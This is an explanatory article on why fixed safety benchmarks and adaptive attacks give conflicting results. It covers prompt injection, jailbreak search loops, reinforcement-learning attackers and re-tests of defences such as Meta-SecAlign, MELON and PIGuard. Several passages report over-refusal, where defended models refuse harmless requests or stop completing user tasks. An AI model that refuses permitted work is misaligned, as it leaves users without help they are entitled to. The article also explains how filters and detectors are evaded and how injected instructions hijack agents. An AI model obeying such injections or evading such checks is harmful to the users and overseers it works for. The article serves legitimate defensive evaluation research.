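# When static safety benchmarks and interactive adversarial testing disagree about an intervention

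## Fixed test sets and live adversaries: what each measures

The two main ways to test a safety measure in a language model are to run a fixed list of prompts and to have an opponent keep trying to make the measure fail. The two can give opposite results. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained a model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and only about 2% of the attacks in a standard test set still worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, let a program revise its attacks against that model as it went along, and it succeeded in 96% of cases.

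A fixed test set, or static benchmark, consists of prompts or scenarios written before the test and given unchanged to every system. In a live adversarial test, a person or program uses the system's responses to revise the next attempt. An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs or optimises it against the particular defence under test.

### Interventions and attacks

An intervention is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make it behave more safely. Much of this work is safety training, in which developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it refuses harmful requests or ignores suspicious instructions. To train Meta-SecAlign, for example, Chen and colleagues took ordinary exercises, each with an instruction and some data to apply it to, and planted a second, unrelated instruction in the data. The undefended model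 wrote one answer to the real instruction and another to the planted one, and training then made the first answer more probable relative to the second. The planted instructions followed a few simple patterns that the researchers had chosen in advance.

A system prompt is a block of text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. It takes less work than retraining because it doesn't change the model's weights. When the AI developer Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on the claude.ai website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that read the user's input or the main model's output and block what looks dangerous. Some filters let the conversation continue. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's account of filters that send certain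 requests, including those on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to a different model. In unlearning, developers try to remove a body of dangerous knowledge from the model, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals finds little to extract.

The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads on the user's behalf, and the model may follow them against the user's interest.

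### Two fixed tests, step by step

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a common test for jailbreaks. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. The tester turns each behaviour into one or more prompts; in the plainest version, the prompt is the request itself. The model answers up to a standard limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), always choosing the likeliest next token so that a second run gives the same text. A judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a safety failure, then marks each answer 1 or 0. For most behaviours, the judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. For copyright violations, it is a program that looks for the protected text.

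The attack success rate (ASR) for a behaviour y is the average of those marks over N prompts:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is a prompt, f(xᵢ) the model's answer and c the judge. A good deal hangs on c. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a failure if the model clearly tried to exhibit the behaviour, even if the code it wrote would not run, because they want to measure the safeguards separately from the model's competence. They also found that, under older judges that searched answers for set phrases, changing the length of the answers alone could shift the ASR by up to 30%.

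The usual test for prompt injection is AgentDojo, on which Chen and colleagues got their 2%. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated workplaces for agents, which are language models that can call tools such as an email client. The workplaces are an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might want to know how many appointments she has today, while the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. The benchmark inserts the attack text where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as in an incoming email. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which make 240 pairs. The other three workplaces add 105, 140 and 144, for a total of 629. By 2026 the number of combinations had passed 900, according to *Assessing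 Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo uses an ordinary program, not a language model, to inspect the simulated workplace afterwards and check, for example, whether the code was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this because a good injection might also take over a model acting as judge. They report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, the share of cases under attack where it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the share of cases where the attacker's goal is achieved, which is the ASR.

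Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo as a framework to which others could add new attacks, rather than as a static benchmark. They argue that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack. But AgentDojo came with a handful of stock attacks, and many researchers testing defences have run those. HarmBench also includes both fixed and live attacks. Its 18 attack methods include plain requests and GCG, which uses a model's internal calculations to search for text that breaks that same model. Whether a test is fixed or live thus depends on where the attack text comes from, not on which benchmark is used.

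### A live test, step by step

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select, and update. Their automated search against Meta-SecAlign ran in AgentDojo on the same sort of case. One language model proposes several candidate injections. The program plants each one, runs the agent, and records what the agent wrote and which tools it called. A second language model reads that record and scores the candidate from 1 to 10, because a bare "failed" would not show which candidates came closer to succeeding. The program keeps the promising candidates, gives them and their scores to the first model, and repeats the loop. It stops when an injection succeeds or after 800 queries.

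Nasr and colleagues also had people run the loop by hand, in a contest where more than 500 participants submitted injections, watched the agent's actions and tried again. On one challenge, 0.4% of submissions worked, but at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the researchers used to compare people with the automated search. The share of attempts that work and the share of targets that eventually fall can be very far apart. Both are called attack success rate (ASR), so a reported ASR needs to specify which one it measures.

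The 800 queries are an attack budget, which can also be measured in turns, hours, computing power or money. Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose a large budget because they wanted to know whether a defence holds at all, and they consider a defence broken even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of rented processors. This is standard in computer security, but an operator who suspends accounts after a few suspicious attempts might reasonably care about a much smaller budget.

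An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their budget. They may see only the text the system returns. With somewhat more access, they also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, so they can tell which failed attempts came close. With the full weights, they can calculate how changes to the input would change the output. They can also retrain the model, which is why developers who publish their weights face a harder problem than those who keep them on a server.

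An attacker's budget and access are part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about who attacks, what they know, what they can reach and what counts as success. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge, and capabilities and access. Chen and colleagues specify an attacker who can write into the untrusted data and knows the user's request, but cannot alter the user's messages or make the software treat injected text as one of them. They count an attack as successful even if the agent also finishes the user's task.

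### Three questions behind the word "safe"

A tester who calls a model safe may mean that ordinary use rarely goes wrong, that a determined attacker cannot succeed, or that the model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. A model can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

Estimating how often ordinary use goes wrong requires prompts that resemble what users send. It also requires many of them, because a run with no failures on a finite sample gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows. HarmBench is a poor sample for this purpose because its requests are harmful by design and presumably rare in everyday traffic.

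A determined attacker searches for an attack that works and can then reuse it, rather than drawing attempts at random from a list. A low average attack success rate on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that an intervention will stop him, unless the set contains the attacks he would find.

A model that refuses everything would pass any test made only of harmful prompts. Some fixed sets guard against this by mixing safe and unsafe prompts. One is XSTest, a set of 450 prompts and one of five sets that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combine into a standard suite in *HELM Safety*. SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, had an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo, but the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Chen and colleagues trace this partly to the training data, where the planted instruction always came last, so the model learned to ignore the last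 instruction even when it came from the user. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect in undefended models, where the weaker ones often resisted attack only because they weren't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task.

Current models show the same tension. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attributes much of Fable 5's apparent robustness against adaptive search to the model declining to engage. Whether declining to engage is a fault depends on how many legitimate users the model turns away, which an attack success rate does not measure.

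### When two results disagree

Two tests of an intervention disagree when they support opposite conclusions about the same claim. Many apparent conflicts don't meet this condition. If a model refuses harmful requests well but is vulnerable to prompt injection, the results don't conflict because they concern different threats. The results also don't conflict if a filter blocks attackers but frustrates chemistry students who have legitimate questions.

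The mismatch is less obvious when two numbers have the same label but measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, one with an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% and the other, GCG, with 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, whereas GCG got one response. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think the method with the higher ASR is better.

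Judge errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on exactly half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. The expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss real failures in one system and raise false alarms about the other. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, found no single protocol that testers apply consistently across the leading models, so differences of this sort are common.

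By that strict standard, the two Meta-SecAlign figures measure different quantities. The fixed test used a stock attack text, while the live test allowed up to 800 queries per case. The static-to-adaptive gap (the ASR under adaptive attack minus the ASR on fixed attacks for the same defence) always risks mixing the effect of adaptation with the effect of trying more often. The second effect can be large. Chouldechova and colleagues reached an ASR of 83% on an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, by turning up its randomness and sampling 50 responses to each unaltered harmful request.

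The disagreement over Meta-SecAlign is therefore about what conclusions the results support, not how the reductions were calculated. The live test is consistent with the claim that the training stops the stock attacks in AgentDojo, but it contradicts the broader claim that the training protects agents from prompt injection if the threat model includes someone who can try a few hundred times. Both tests used AgentDojo's cases and its programmed checks, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the different results. The choice of cases also explains little, since the stock attack had an ASR of 5% on the 80 cases that Nasr and colleagues sampled. Their search succeeded every time against the undefended model, and the training reduced that rate by four percentage points.

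## What each kind of test can prove

The difference between a fixed test and a live one can be put in terms of h(x), the probability that a system fails on input x. A fixed test takes inputs from some distribution Q and estimates the average failure rate:

average = E[h(x)], with x drawn from Q

An attacker looks for the input most likely to cause a failure among those he can find within his budget:

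worst case = max h(x), over the inputs x within his reach

If a system always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, its average failure rate is 0.0001% and its worst-case failure rate is 100%. A fixed test of ordinary size will almost certainly miss that prompt, but an attacker may find it, depending on how they search.

The average and the worst case can differ even among variants of a single attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures for this. Variant sensitivity is (best − mean)/best, where best and mean are the highest and the average ASR among the variants. Union coverage is the share of harmful requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Suppose ten variants each succeed on a different tenth of the requests. Every variant then has an ASR of 10%, so variant sensitivity is zero, but union coverage is 100% because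 an attacker who tries all ten variants succeeds on every request.

### A clean result on a fixed test

Suppose that a model gets through n prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

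If a model fails on none of n test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so the limit for a perfect score is about 0.58% (the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one in 174). A model with a perfect score could therefore still fail on one in 200 prompts of the same kind, or 5,000 in a million.

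In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur uses similar arithmetic to work out which claims a clean result permits. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The number of prompts needed to reduce those odds by a given factor depends heavily on p:

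| Higher failure rate (p) | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A clean run on AdvBench is decent evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100. It is much weaker evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a model that failed that often would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. She also disagrees that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the top row of the table supports her.

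Kaur calculates that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both outcomes favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%. We would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so one failure is closer to what the lower rate would produce. By Kaur's formulas, a clean run outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when p, the higher rate, is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

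The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, but real benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 2%. Kaur regards this correction as a first approximation. The failure rates in the table are also assumed. Nobody has measured the real rates for most catastrophic harms, so a developer may not know which row applies.

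The bound's most serious limitation is that it covers only the distribution the prompts came from. If all of a model's failures come from inputs that users often send but the test almost never samples, the test could keep finding no failures, even with larger samples, while most users saw them. To see how far benchmarks are from ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, however, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

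### Who moves first

Even a perfect sample of past attacks would be an imperfect guide to future ones, because attackers change their methods in response to the defence. A game with two attacks and two defences, where each defence stops only one of the attacks, shows how much this can matter. If the attacker must choose first, the developer picks the defence that stops the chosen attack, and the ASR is 0%. If the developer must choose first, the attacker picks the attack that gets through, and the ASR is 100%, even though the available defences are the same.

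For any failure rate L(d, a) that depends on the defence d and the attack a, the general rule is

max over a of min over d of L(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of L(d, a)

The developer answers a known attack on the left, while the attacker answers a known defence on the right, which is never worse for the attacker. A public test set puts the developer in the easier position on the left. This is partly true even if she never looks at the test set, because nobody wrote its prompts with her defence in mind. Once she releases a product, the attacker can study it for as long as he likes. She can patch the holes he finds, but he can then respond to the patch. Anthropic also warns in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) that fixed datasets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

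The order of moves can reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose defence A fails on 1% of prompts, scattered so that finding one failure doesn't help an attacker find the next. Defence B fails on only 0.1%, but those prompts share a pattern, and an attacker who learns it can make any harmful request work by rewriting it to fit. B is therefore weaker against an attacker who adapts, but on a fixed test of 1,000 random prompts it looks ten times safer, because it fails about once and A fails about ten times.

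The comparison reverses for an attacker who wants answers to 100 different harmful requests. Against A, he needs about 100 rewordings per request, or 10,000 attempts. Against B, he needs about 1,000 blind attempts to hit the pattern once, and if he recognises it, one more attempt for each of the 100 requests, or about 1,100 in total. A therefore takes him about nine times as many attempts as B. But an attacker with one request and only 50 blind attempts would succeed about 39% of the time against A and 5% against B, so B is safer against him, in agreement with the fixed test. The reversal therefore depends on an attacker who can reuse what he finds or find the pattern faster than by blind attempts.

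Feedback can help an attacker find failures faster than blind search, which needs about 1/p attempts on average to find a failure with probability p. Suppose a prompt works only if 20 yes-or-no features all have the right values. A random prompt has about a one in a million chance of working. But if each attempt also produces a score that improves whenever one more feature is right, the attacker can fix the features one at a time and finish after about 20 changes. This is why Nasr and colleagues scored failed attempts from 1 to 10. Kaur says this kind of shortcut would overturn her limits on what testing can establish for rare harms, and calls it the most important open question about them. Feedback from real models will be messier than in this example, but it can still help an attacker do much better than chance.

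### Repeated attempts

The simplest attacker learns nothing and just tries again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula is correct for a single target, but people often apply it to an average over many targets, where it can be badly wrong.

In published results, Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate (ASR) for prompt injection was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. These figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests agents that use tools, although VentureBeat presented them as results for coding, from an attacker that adapts to the model. The security company Gray Swan built ART from a public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest, in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22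 models. The original version of ART contains 4,700 of the attacks, aimed at 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder accordingly describes the 4.7% as the success rate of a single "very strong" attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often malicious text in general would succeed.

In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) transcribed Anthropic's chart of the results for five models. The table compares those results with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt figures.

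| Model (with thinking) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
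| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, and the gap for Opus 4.5 grows from about 5 points at ten attempts to 36 at a hundred. This is probably because some targets are harder to break than others. The easy ones are broken early, and further attempts against them don't raise the ASR. If 63% of the targets had a 7.5% chance of being broken at each attempt and the other 37% were never broken, the ASR would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly the measured pattern.

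Other mixtures might fit about as well, and the fit doesn't show that 37% of the targets are safe. ART is still a fixed test, even with repeated attempts. The original version has about 107 attacks for each behaviour, so a hundred attempts use up most of the list. An attacker who writes a new attack might still succeed on a behaviour that survived those.

Attackers that adapt can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 on coding tasks with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that changes its attacks as it learns what works. With extended thinking, the model had an ASR of 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200, where the formula predicts 45%. Learning from failures should raise the chance of success from one attempt to the next, while a core of difficult targets keeps the total low. Two data points aren't enough to separate these effects. The pattern is weaker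 in a newer model, Claude Opus 5. According to the figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), its ASR on another benchmark rose from 0.2% after one attempt to 2.0% after 15, where the formula predicts 3.0%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the mathematics behind this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Each target's chance of resisting k attempts falls exponentially with k, but the share of all targets that resist can fall much more slowly, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. They proved that this slower decline occurs when the density of targets with a very small success probability p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only then. In jailbreak data for 159 HarmBench prompts, most models had such a tail of very difficult prompts. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, since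 every prompt eventually broke it, and its ASR rose faster than the k⁻ᵇ law predicts.

### Predicting failures that a test did not find

A tester who knows how difficulty varies can estimate what a larger attack would achieve. The obvious method is to attack each request 100 times, record its success rate and apply 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to each request separately. This gives estimates that are too low, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero and counts as safe for ever. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assumed that the success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

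ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. A small α means many difficult requests and slow growth. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method.

They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model did better at first, but random changes to letters and capitals had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A benchmark that allows one attempt per request can therefore underrate the attack that is more effective over repeated attempts.

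The shape of the curve is still in dispute. A theoretical model in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) predicts that the ASR does not follow a clean power law, contrary to Feng and colleagues. This disagreement matters little for a tenfold extrapolation that someone has checked, but it could matter a lot for an unchecked ten-thousandfold one.

Feng and colleagues predict what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked what happens when a model receives many more different queries than its developer tested. Each query has a probability p of producing a response that contains the dangerous information, and p may be small without being zero. These probabilities show how close a model came to failing, even if it never failed in the test. Jones and colleagues converted each one into a score, −log(−log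 p), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

To check their forecasting method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they looked for a specific harmful sentence as the failure, because they could calculate its probability without generating thousands of responses. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but it may be good enough for deciding whether to delay a release. About a third of forecasts of this kind were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical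 method. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is likely to work, because many small probabilities add up.

For ordinary use, this is an improvement on the 3/n bound. Against attackers, it has the same weakness, because it assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state that their simulated adversaries do not adapt and that real ones may. For example, a random sample of 900 prompts has a 41% chance of containing none that fit Defence B's pattern. The ten highest scores would then all come from unrelated prompts, so a line through them would give no hint of the pattern. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the increase from a typical test to a popular model's traffic is far larger.

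### What a failed attack proves

Jones and colleagues point out that the alternative, searching for failures directly, can err in both directions. A search may find failures too rare for any user to encounter, or it may miss common ones because it looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

A successful attack is easy to interpret. If the judge is right and the attacker kept to the threat model, the claim that no such attacker can succeed is false. How much a failed attack proves depends on how good the attacker was. Kaur gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against a vulnerable system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is vulnerable by

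(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

If a campaign would break 90% of vulnerable systems (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% of safe ones (q₀ = 0.1), one failed campaign divides the odds that a system is vulnerable by nine. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much. If the campaign would break only 10% of vulnerable systems and no safe ones, a failed campaign reduces the odds by just 10%.

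A campaign that breaks nearly everything also provides little evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure of the campaign that cut the odds ninefold. Nasr and colleagues' search beat Meta-SecAlign almost as often as it beat the undefended model, so a single success is little evidence of which model the attacker faced. It still shows that the attack worked, which may be all an operator needs to know.

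Kaur warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous response, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh search. To estimate q₁, the tester must also try the same attack on a system known to be vulnerable. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how well their attacks work on them.

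A result for Opus 4.5 shows why that comparison is useful. When the model controlled a computer with extended thinking turned on, Shade failed in every scenario, even after 200 attempts. Shade can clearly find weaknesses in similar systems, since Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios against the same model without extended thinking and in 85.7% against Sonnet 4.5. Without those results, its failure might mean only that it is bad at attacking computer use. The test was probably small, however. Both percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, which would fit a set of 14 scenarios, and no successful attacks in 14 scenarios gives a 95% upper limit of 19% on Shade's success rate. Anthropic responded by planning stronger attacks. It has also written, about browser agents, that human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks,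 which is a reason not to rely too heavily on an automated attacker's failure.

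## Published defences re-tested with automated attackers

Work on image classifiers first showed researchers that a defence can pass its original test and still be easy to break. An attacker can fool these classifiers with changes to a picture too small for people to notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradient, the calculation that shows an attacker which small change will help most. This made the standard attack fail, but most of the classifiers were still easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues substituted an approximate gradient and broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the threat model each defence's designers had chosen. Designers then began to test their own defences with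 adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen published defences. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to its defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

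That conclusion is weaker now that language models can do some of the tuning. Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, mostly using language models as attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the re-test the rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds text that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.

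Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and flags the data as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise in the second run. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the data, since the user's request can't be the cause.

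For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attackers they expected to do best. They used the search program described earlier on the eight defences they tested in AgentDojo, and reinforcement learning on the other four. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that it produces more of the outputs that scored well. The attacker model had no safety training, and the researchers gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. It wrote an attack, read the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per case. They also ran GCG, but only on RPO, because they consider attacks based on a model's internal calculations unreliable for text.

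An attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO (GCG succeeded in 96%) and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence, and evaded detection each time. Its early attempts all failed, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it then improved quickly. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because an attacker trained on a score can learn to raise the score without breaking the defence. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker learned that repeating a string many times made the target more likely to echo it.

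For the eight defences in AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues also ran the benchmark's stock attack on the same cases as the search:

| Defence | Model | User tasks completed | ASR, stock attack | ASR, search | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
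| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The fixed test and the search attack disagree less about Spotlighting than the headline figures suggest. Nasr and colleagues report that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates (ASRs) as low as 1% on the stock attack and above 95% under search. But the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, which had an ASR of only 5% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the stock attack's ASR only from 30% to 28%, so it had little effect even on the fixed test. The two tests do conflict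 over Meta-SecAlign (2% in its designers' own test, 96% under search), MELON and PIGuard.

PIGuard held up best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its robustness must come from blocking harmless data, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would last if the filter were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Keeping MELON's design secret helped somewhat. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defence, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the attacker reached 95%.

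The stock attack never worked on a fourth model, GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so the fixed test could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The search had an attack success rate of 75% against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits their results on the other models better than these. They believe that a larger budget would give a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

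### One program against a crowd

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, which had $20,000 in prizes, the participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios used for the comparison, and the search program succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares the combined results of many people, sometimes hundreds, with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The researchers also expect that several independent runs would help the program a lot, because its results vary widely. The contest therefore shows that people can find weaknesses the program misses, but not that a typical skilled person is better at finding them.

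The share of submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. For each defence, the organisers set the same task with and without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks text seems unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, and the prize rules may explain the increase. The organisers paid for the shortest successful injection, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and a few of them could raise the success rate on any challenge. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON, a large enough drop that the defence probably did make the task harder.

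### Re-tests on smaller models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already broken eight prompt-injection defences using older methods. They tested two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, and assumed that the attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defence. For each case, a program searched for a string that would make the agent obey the injected instruction when added to it. If the defence was a filter, the string also had to make the filter classify the text as harmless. The attack success rate was above 50% against every defence. One filter had detected 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the new ones against Vicuna and 10% against Llama.

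These figures show that the defences fail, but not how much they helped. With no defence, the original attacks had an ASR of 56% against Vicuna and only 9% against Llama. When the new attack's ASR against a defended Llama exceeds 50%, the most likely reason is that the attack is much stronger than the original ones, not that the defence weakened the model. Measuring the benefit of a defence would also require running the optimised attack on the undefended model, as Nasr and colleagues did with their search.

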